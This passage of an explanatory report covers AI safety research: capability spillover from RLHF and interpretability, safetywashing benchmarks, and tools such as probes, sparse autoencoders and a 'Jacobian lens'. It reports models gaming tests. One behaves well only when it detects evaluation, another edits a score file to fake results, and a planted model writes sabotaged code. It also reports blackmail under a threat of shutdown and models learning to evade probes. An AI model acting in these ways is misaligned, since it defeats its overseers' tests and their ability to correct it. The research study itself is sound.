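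### If AGI comes from language models instead

Researchers may be preparing for the wrong kind of AI. Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's theory would contribute little to AI safety if large language models can reach AGI without continuous learning or an explicit model of the world.

Byrnes guesses that language models will stall before they reach AGI. He has a demanding idea of AGI, something like a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. In his reviews of both 2024 and 2025, he conceded that language models hadn't stalled yet and joked that they would "any day now". His forecast has no date, so it is hard to refute, but each further year of progress should make people less confident in it.

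His other defence doesn't depend on the forecast. Nobody knows what kind of algorithm will produce AGI, so different researchers should prepare for different kinds, and he thinks very few are preparing for brain-like AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 10% chance of working like a brain and that 1% of safety researchers work on that case. One more researcher on it could easily do more good than one more on language models.

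*My research agenda and work*, by a researcher who expects dangerous AI to come from language models, grants that Byrnes's scenario could happen first. It also predicts that developers will add continuous learning to language models. That might make some of Byrnes's work relevant even if dangerous AI does come from language models. Byrnes himself has suggested that developers could gradually converge on brain-like methods.

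### Whether human drives would make an AI safe

Human drives also produce cruelty and a desire to dominate. Byrnes does not want to build an AI with bloodlust or a craving for status, and thinks copying every human instinct would be a terrible idea. He wants to understand the instincts so that developers can choose which ones to copy.

Choosing which drives to give an AI may be hard because, as he was surprised to conclude, compassion and spite depend on related mechanisms. If the same circuit can produce either one, depending on how the AI regards a person, developers couldn't get rid of spite just by leaving out a drive, and would also have to control whom the AI comes to dislike.

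Byrnes's biggest worry is that social instincts might only work well in somebody who lives at human speed, in a human society, where others have enough power to push back. His evidence that the approach could work is that at least a few people turn out wise and kind. But those people spent their whole lives among others roughly as powerful as they were, and an AI that thinks much faster than people might have no such equals.

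The main alternative he has considered is to give an AI particular desires directly, such as wanting to follow the law. He fears these desires might not survive as the AI keeps learning and discovers new options. He thinks both plans have severe and possibly insoluble problems, and he doesn't have a better idea.

He spent most of 2025 trying to turn his neuroscience into a plan for alignment, and compared it to wading through mud. Someone could understand why people care about each other and still not know how to make an AI care, so even if neuroscientists studied the brain in the order he wants, somebody could copy the cortex before anyone knows how to make an AI care. For 2026 he planned to work towards either reward functions and training environments written in pseudocode, or a proof that no solution exists.

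## 2022 to 2026: How safety research can add to the danger

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to study the brain's drives before they study how it learns, because knowledge of how the brain learns could help people build AGI. Research on AI models can have the same problem. Since 2022, people have argued about several cases where work meant to make AI safer or to understand it also helped make it more capable or more profitable. They have also said that safety research could backfire by making a company confident enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back, or by postponing a disaster until AI is powerful enough to make it much worse.

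### Training models on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people like. In OpenAI's version, developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and train it to imitate good answers written by people. People then compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

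Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 because he saw it as a first step towards alignment. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users by January, according to an estimate by the bank UBS. ChatGPT brought a lot of money into AI, so some people blamed RLHF for speeding up the race.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thinks it is hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems before anyone has tried the basic solution, and that later proposals use many of the same techniques. He also thinks RLHF added little to AI capabilities, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF eventually. In his view, avoiding RLHF might have backfired, because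 people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He guesses that his own work at OpenAI made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought this was far too low. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and easy to talk to, and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

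They came closer to agreeing once they compared numbers. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that this might bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would go towards AGI more directly than most AI investment does, making it three to five times as harmful. Applied to Christiano's one or two weeks, that gives three to ten weeks. The critic also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than this.

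The evidence on how much RLHF itself contributed is messy. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, then trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two that showed a real but modest improvement, though the models may also have differed in their other training. The critic argued that RLHF was hard to replace, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes turned hostile and which he considered commercially unviable. But he was relying on someone else's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF.

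If these estimates are roughly right, RLHF brought advanced AI forward by weeks, and it was worth doing if it brought understanding forward by more than that. Nobody in the discussion estimated how far it advanced understanding. Christiano also argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway. If so, both effects were smaller, because those others would also have produced the safety benefits a little later.

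### From induction heads to a faster language model

Unlike the RLHF researchers, who wanted to change how models behave, interpretability researchers only want to understand how models work. But their findings can also help people design new ones.

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of the earlier text. This needs much less computation for long texts, but in 2022 these models were still worse than transformers at language.

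Anthropic's researchers had found that small language models learn from examples using "induction heads", attention patterns that continue repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely to come next.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) turned this finding into a test for state space models. In one task, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. In a related task, the model had to remember which value went with which key.

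They then designed a new layer, H3, to pass these tests. Suppose a text pairs the letter *a* with the number 3. One part of the layer holds the last few tokens, so it can detect that the 3 came right after *a*. A second part stores the 3 for the rest of the text. When *a* appears again, the layer multiplies what it has stored by the current input, which passes the 3 to the output. H3 scored 100% on the first task and 99.8% on the second.

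H3 also did better than the two older state space models on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The older models scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0, and a transformer of similar size scored 20.6. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6, and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers. But one of the older state space models scored 19.8 when Fu and colleagues gave it two attention layers, so H3 accounts for little of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer.

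*Hungry Hungry Hippos* clearly shows that interpretability can inspire capability research, but it's harder to say how much the paper mattered. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, credits the paper's model, H3, as the first to close most of the gap with attention. It also describes the paper's fast convolution code as a direct ancestor of later code, but the convolution work doesn't seem to depend on induction heads. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a discussion of H3, one commenter knew of no real capability advance from interpretability, especially none that had lasted as models grew.

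*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* suggests that this commenter was looking too narrowly. It argues that studying attention, including the tokens that attract an oddly large share of it, has led to many fundamental improvements. Someone worried about spillover would find these improvements alarming, but the essay defends interpretability, counts them as successes, and calls for more methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models.

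### Whether to publish interpretability research

Partly because of H3, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote in 2023 about whether interpretability researchers should publish their work. They thought publishing was good by default, since it lets others check and build on results. But most people at a machine learning conference care more about capability than alignment, and nobody can take back a published paper. A few findings probably have most of the impact, so five harmless papers are little evidence that the sixth will be harmless.

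They recommended showing work that could greatly advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They expected fundamental insights into how networks work to be riskier than tools that only detect something or another example of a known mechanism.

Soares also wanted researchers to keep some interpretability work private, as MIRI had done with its theory. He didn't think the field was close to any important capability insight, but he expected that if it ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, it would find serious capability improvements on the way. He hoped that people in different organisations could share their findings while promising not to use them to advance capability.

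Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought secrecy would do more harm than publishing because it would hold back a young field. He thought choosing what to study mattered more than deciding what to publish, and he feared that people in the field would gain status by making models better rather than by understanding them. Stephen Casper, another researcher, said that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it.

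Soares and Nanda did agree that interpretability had done little for capability by 2023. Nanda thought this was because researchers weren't very good at it yet, so the small effect up to then is weak evidence of what will happen if interpretability starts to work.

### Interpretability as a training method

By 2026 at least one company, the startup Goodfire, was trying to use interpretability to make models better. It had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes a "model design environment" that the company uses with customers for work that includes training models.

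*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a Goodfire essay by Thomas McGrath, proposes breaking each training update into parts that people can recognise, then choosing which ones the model learns. For example, a model trained on texts in which somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate would ordinarily learn both, but with this method it could learn only the arithmetic. Eventually, a language model with a list of principles could make this choice for every piece of training data.

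McGrath expects this to improve alignment and to let models learn more from less data. The second is a capability gain, and because both benefits come from the same tool, getting one without the other would be difficult.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version from Goodfire. A probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal activity, flags claims that the model may have made up. Reinforcement learning then uses the probe's readings as rewards to teach the model to correct itself when it is unsure. This makes the model more truthful and, presumably, easier to sell.

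Training on a probe could also make it unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* asks whether Goodfire is making this mistake, which critics call "the Most Forbidden Technique". If it is, researchers would lose some of their ability to understand models while the models became more capable.

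McGrath agrees that the simple version fails. In Goodfire's version, the probe reads a frozen copy of the model that training doesn't change, so the model can't get a better score just by rearranging its internal activity. He says the method kept working through billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect made-up claims in the trained model. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own report about a fairly harmless behaviour, since making up a date doesn't involve a plan to hide it.

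He also suggests using some interpretability techniques for training and keeping others for testing. This would work best if the techniques fail in different ways, because training on one could spoil another that relies on the same internal signal. A reply under *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* offers a "highly contingent" defence of using interpretability in rewards, and gives human compassion as an example. In Byrnes's theory, innate circuits similarly reward people partly for what they are thinking.

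### Whether safety scores measure safety

People who want to avoid spillover need a way to tell improvements in safety from improvements in capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks can distinguish the two.

They gave each model a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the single combination of results on which the models differed most, and for 26 chat models it accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe on that benchmark.

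| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people should prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks to make it misbehave | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply agree with the user | −66.8% |
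| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The first four benchmarks look much like capability tests, since different capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues found this resemblance in around half of the safety benchmarks they studied. A company could train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and present the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this "safetywashing".

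How researchers measure calibration can greatly affect how closely the score tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. In language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. The first gets a better Brier score because it is more accurate.

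The study shows that more capable models score better on many safety tests, but it doesn't directly measure whether safety research makes models more capable. A high correlation is still a reason for concern. If a problem shrinks as models improve, research on it may do little to make understanding come sooner, and capability research may be the easiest way to raise the safety score.

A low correlation doesn't prove that spillover is small either. Sycophancy got worse as these models became more capable, but a company that learned to fix it might also have a better chatbot to sell. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their results provide little evidence about the research that the understanding-first strategy depends on most.

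### When partial understanding makes people confident

Safety research could also do harm without making models more capable. A company might learn just enough about a model to feel comfortable releasing it, when it would otherwise have waited.

RLHF could add to the danger because it can reward answers that only seem true to the raters, a problem that *Compendium of problems with RLHF* also lists. Christiano accepts that RLHF can hide symptoms, but points out that researchers can still train models without it to see what it hides. He also doubts that visible problems would force companies to find deeper solutions, because they could use other superficial fixes.

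Some simple algebra shows when a safety test would make things worse. Let d be the chance that a new model is dangerous, r the chance that the company would release it without a test, and m the share of dangerous models that the test misses. Without the test, the chance of releasing a dangerous model is dr. If the company uses the test and releases every model that passes and no others, the chance is dm. The test therefore helps only if

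m < r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 30% and m is 20%. A company that would release anything reduces its risk from 30% to 6% by using the test. But a very cautious company that would have released only one model in ten *raises* its risk from 3% to 6%. False confidence is therefore mostly a danger for careful companies, and competition makes it less important by pushing r up for everybody. (The calculation ignores the benefits of releasing safe models, which the cautious company also gives up.)

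The company also has to know m, the share of dangerous models its test misses. If it thinks m is 20% when it is really 60%, the risk is 18%, and the test helps only a company that would have released more than 60% of its models without it. Models that can detect testing could raise m without anyone noticing.

This is hard to prove because companies rarely say what they would have done without a reassuring result. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* discusses a ChatGPT update that was too eager to agree with users. OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt "off", but OpenAI released it anyway. Goodfire thinks better tools could have turned this vague impression into something specific enough to act on. The case would be an example of false confidence only if some other test had reassured OpenAI enough to change its decision.

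### If a disaster is certain anyway

The most radical objection applies even to safety measures that work. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask their readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't save her in the end, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones. They think safety measures for AI might be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

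1. AI will certainly fail at some point. They suggest counting as a failure any event in which AI is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

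The fourth premise is hard to dispute here. Cappelen and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety keeps getting harder to achieve while causing damage stays easy. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance.

This makes failure plausible but not certain. If the chance of failure stayed at 5% a year, the chance of avoiding failure for 50 years would be about 8%. But if the yearly chance started at 5% and halved every year, the chance of never having a failure would be about 90%. The long-term risk therefore depends heavily on whether safety keeps improving. People might also stop making AI more powerful, a possibility that Cappelen and colleagues leave for further research.

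The second premise is plausible if nothing else changes, but safety research can change how bad a failure is at a given level of power, as Cappelen and colleagues admit. If the climber had handles, she would get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall. Understanding an AI's motivations might work the same way. A powerful AI that cares about people and makes a mistake would probably do less damage than an equally powerful one that doesn't care about them.

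One warning is that measures to limit damage can also make the date of a failure less predictable. If the damage equals the square of the number of years before AI fails, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to happen in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same but the average damage is 125 units. The argument is correct for that damage curve, but a measure that halved the damage would still be well worth having.

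The third premise is most convincing in a race, where AI keeps getting more powerful as long as nothing goes wrong. If developers paused until they understood their systems better, AI wouldn't get more powerful while a failure was delayed.

The argument also has a gap between its second and third premises, because it covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack much worse, because it now hits the town, but it also saves 2,000 lives. Letting AI fail early is better only if the early failure makes later ones less likely or less severe.

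They reply that it might. For example, destroying the village could lead the town to improve its safety measures. But this assumes that safety measures introduced after a disaster do good, which makes it harder to argue that those introduced before one do harm. If a small disaster would reduce the risk of a huge one from 50% to 40%, research that prevents the small disaster has to reduce the risk of the huge one by at least as much, or it makes the huge one more likely. That is possible, but nobody knows whether people would respond to a small disaster by stopping or by repairing the fault and carrying on.

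Cappelen and colleagues also point out that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which could make it dangerous sooner. This is another example of spillover, and it doesn't depend on failure being certain.

### What makes spillover small

Much of the difference comes from who else wants the result. RLHF turned a text predictor into something millions of people wanted to use, which is why its critic said it solved a commercial bottleneck. Research on a problem that costs companies money will probably have more spillover than research on one that only matters if an AI tries to take over. Companies will also work on problems that cost them money without help from safety researchers, so those researchers add less by working on them.

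In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one commenter argues that the aim of the research matters too. Anthropic's work on induction heads explored how transformers work in general, so anyone designing a new architecture could use it. The commenter contrasts this with a project that set out to study models' values and found a way to steer the models by adding numbers to their internal activity. Since capability is easier to improve than alignment and has more people working on it, a general discovery will probably help capability first.

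Another participant replied that general research can reveal problems nobody knew to look for. This is a serious objection for the understanding-first strategy, because people don't yet know what dangerous motivations would look like inside a model. Researchers could also do exploratory research but publish only the parts that bear on a safety problem, but they would need to recognise which parts are safe to share.

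Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. This makes the research more useful, since scaling won't solve these problems, but the solutions could still make models more capable.

Hobbhahn and Chan distinguish detecting something from explaining how a network works, which is probably the easiest distinction to apply. A probe that only warns people about made-up claims doesn't improve the model's performance. But Goodfire used such a probe as a training signal, so even a detector's spillover into capabilities stays small only if nobody trains on it.

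## 2023 to 2026: Reading the motivations of trained models

The spillover from interpretability is easier to accept if researchers can use it to find out in time what models are trying to do. Dario Amodei warned in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that they might not find out in time. He described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and thought interpretability was behind.

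Amodei wanted to look inside models because their behaviour is poor evidence about deception. He compared judging them by their behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. How they answer might be informative, but it isn't reliable. He also thought the lack of good evidence was why the argument about AI risk had become so polarised. Nobody had caught a model thinking about how to gain power, so people had only theoretical arguments. Some found these completely convincing and others laughable, and he sympathised with both sides.

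He hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI. Developers would scan a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, change its training and scan it again. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both guesses were right, the scanner would arrive three to nine years after that AI.

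Anthropic's own target, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, was earlier but sounds less demanding. Meeting it would help a great deal with ordinary faults but might not prevent the irreversible failures that worry Carlsmith. Amodei didn't see the race as all or nothing, because he thought each advance would improve the odds. He also hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability, though by his own dates this would close only part of the gap.

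### Three ways to look inside a model

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers mean.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. To detect harmful requests, for example, researchers record the numbers that a model produces for many requests that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. They then look for a set of weights that makes the sum

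score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, where h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the list. A probe costs very little to run. However, researchers have to know what they are looking for and have examples of it, which is awkward for a motivation that nobody has seen before.

A sparse autoencoder finds concepts in a network without anybody choosing them in advance. Researchers wanted this because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* mentions a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of activations for each concept. Two neurons could represent five concepts if activations of 0.5 and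 0 meant "dog", 1 and 0.5 meant "apple", and other pairs meant the other three. The drawback is that two concepts present at once can look like a third.

The autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It rewrites the model's list of numbers, h, as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. There are usually many more features than neurons, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so only a few are present at any moment. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong.

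The best-known results from this method date from 2023 and 2024. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted many understandable features from a one-layer language model. In 2024 Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of the total.

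Features show which concepts are present but not how the model uses them. To study how they are used, Anthropic's researchers draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how some features influence others on the way to an answer. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates a feature for "Texas". The features for "Texas" and "capital" together then activate the one for "Austin". In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen compares this work to biology, because researchers check what a part does by switching it off and seeing what changes.

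An attribution graph explains only one answer. To find a motivation, researchers would have to see the same goal in many graphs. When Amodei wrote his essay, they had found only a few circuits, mostly by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

Researchers can't easily check whether a method finds a model's real motivations when nobody knows what those motivations are. Anthropic addressed this with an "auditing game", in which one team deliberately trained a problem into a model and several other teams tried to identify it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the problem was a hidden goal, added by further training and unknown to the investigators. Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

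This is better evidence than a plausible story about a feature, because the teams' answers could be checked against the planted goal. But the teams knew there was something to find, while someone auditing a new model doesn't know that and may have to decide what to conclude after finding nothing. The planted goal could also be easier to find than one that emerges gradually from ordinary training.

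Games like this could still show how many dangerous models a test misses, a question raised by the argument about false confidence. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of new models have a dangerous goal, and that auditors find 75% of planted goals and never raise a false alarm. If they detect real dangerous goals at the same rate, a model that passes the audit still has one about 2.7% of the time. If auditors find only 30%, the figure is about 7.2%, not much below the original 10%. Researchers can't estimate the detection rate from one model with one planted goal. They would need dozens of models, with goals of different kinds.

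### Simple methods do better

Researchers who tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks were mostly disappointed. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They wanted a detector that would keep working on requests unlike those in its training data, and they had expected one built from the autoencoder's understandable features to do this well. It did worse than a linear probe, and the team decided to put much less effort into basic research on autoencoders.

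*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that simpler methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders at finding misleading patterns in data and spotting poor-quality datasets, although the autoencoders had looked promising at first.

There is also evidence that autoencoders often find the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check whether autoencoders found them. In the conference version of the paper, three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This can happen because different sets of features can add up to the same data, just as 5 + 7 and 4 + 8 both make 12. Researchers had often judged autoencoders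 by how well they reproduced the data.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that people have been using sparse autoencoders for the wrong purpose. The tool may be worse than other methods at acting on a concept somebody already has in mind, they say, but it is especially good at finding concepts nobody had thought of. Finding new concepts is more important for the understanding-first strategy. An investigator can check a suspicious feature with other methods, so the tool can provide useful leads even if it is often wrong.

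Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had become more pessimistic about the whole field. Robert Wiblin, introducing a September 2025 interview with him, wrote that the most ambitious version of interpretability Nanda once dreamed of was "probably dead". Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, which he called simple and boring, and that people needed a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence.

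A few months later his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team gave several reasons. Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers remove part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. The behaviour people worry about also increasingly comes from large models that use tools and reason at length, and most interpretability methods work poorly on those. The team now chooses a measurable task that stands in for an important problem, then tries the simplest methods first.

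Nanda (2025) illustrated this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with work at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on the model, and the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. The researchers took two prompts, one of which seemed more like a test, and calculated the difference in the model's internal activity between them. When they subtracted this difference while the model was running, a method called steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

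They did this without understanding much of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The 8% may not be the true rate, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the test and can have side effects that look like misalignment. The result is still alarming, and it shows why 0% should not have reassured anybody.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the DeepMind team, objects to judging research by a chosen measure. It describes older interpretability research as a slow bet that understanding networks will eventually prove useful in ways nobody can specify. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, partly because it takes seriously the chance that AGI is only two to five years away. If AGI does arrive that soon, research that needs decades will not be finished in time. If AGI is further away, the team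 still expects measurable steps to work better, but the case for abandoning slow research is weaker.

### Reading words the model hasn't produced

Tests and written reasoning have become less reliable evidence of what models are trying to do, so a way to read their unwritten reasoning would be very useful. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a way to do this by looking for internal activity that makes a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

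Let h be the list of numbers at some layer, and z the list at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next token. For any prompt, researchers can calculate how much each number in z would change if they changed a number in h very slightly. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts and over many positions in each text:

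J = average of ∂z/∂h

They multiply J by the model's current activity and apply the model's final step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list of words. Averaging picks out activity that would tend to make the model produce a word in many contexts, rather than activity that happens to do so in one.

To test whether the words found by this method, the "Jacobian lens", were part of Claude's reasoning or only a side effect of it, the researchers swapped them. They gave Claude a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four questions, about the capital, language,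 continent and currency, and all four answers changed to the correct ones for China.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that these patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. The researchers compare the patterns to a theory of conscious access in people, but don't claim that the model feels anything.

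Anthropic used the lens in three cases that bear more directly on motivations:

- In an artificial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. It never threatened blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it threatened blackmail some of the time.
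- In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had the job of improving a system's performance score. It edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false numbers.
- Researchers had deliberately trained another model to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests where its code looked unremarkable, the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of its answer. An unmodified model showed nothing similar.

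The sabotage case comes closest to reading a motivation, because the words appeared even when the model wasn't visibly acting on it. But somebody had put that motivation in the model. With Opus 4.6, the cheating was visible in the file, and the lens only added evidence about whether the cheating was intentional.

The blackmail result is harder to interpret. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Nanda points out that suppressing a pattern also makes the model less likely to write that it is in a test. If writing it affects what the model does next, the experiment hasn't isolated the effect of the unwritten thought. He still expects a real effect, since the original model avoided blackmail even when it wrote nothing about a test.

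### What the lens can miss

Nanda's team reproduced the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the lens gives access to part of it. But he expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false alarms. He thinks it is good for coming up with hypotheses about why a model did something, but less good for confirming them.

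One reason is that the lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" may have its own token, but a plan to be helpful for two years and then stop probably doesn't. An investigator would have to guess the plan from fragments, which might also fit something innocent.

The lens may also miss motivations because they may not need working memory. The researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in that language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It apparently does this automatically, without using the part of its activity that the lens can read. If training made flattering users just as automatic, the lens might not detect it.

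Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory about conscious access, note in their part of the commentary that people often give confident but false explanations of their own behaviour. When earlier researchers asked a language model how it had added two numbers, its explanation also had little to do with the method it had used. Reading a model's working memory is probably better than asking it for an explanation, but some causes of its behaviour may not appear in either.

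Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change what the lens shows. They trained a model on what it would say if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its decisions, but never on how it performed the task. Afterwards it behaved dishonestly less often, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens while it worked. Removing those patterns mostly undid the improvement. This is a small step towards setting motivations, which the understanding-first strategy requires as much as reading them. The training also makes the lens somewhat harder to trust on that model, because a model that has learned what to say about honesty will tend to show the right words. Researchers therefore need to check its behaviour separately, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

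Developers have begun to use these methods when they audit models before release, and they publish results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The contributions so far are fairly narrow. Steering exposed a misleading test result for Sonnet 4.5, and the lens helped explain one incident with Opus 4.6, but neither gave Anthropic a list of everything the model was disposed to pursue. In his commentary, Nanda still judges the lens useful enough to reproduce for auditing Google's Gemini models. He also expects methods like it to become more important, because larger models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

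### Whether neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, suggested in his 15 October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had been trying to solve the wrong problem. He argued that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers had failed to recognise it.

Cammarata had helped to spread the opposite view. He co-wrote the 2020 research that drew attention to the cat-and-car neuron, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He now thinks the neuron detects a pointed V shape, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

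He thinks many other mixtures have a similar explanation. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last meanings look unrelated on their own, but each meaning grew out of the one before. If networks usually work like this, researchers can study neurons directly, without first using an autoencoder to separate their meanings.

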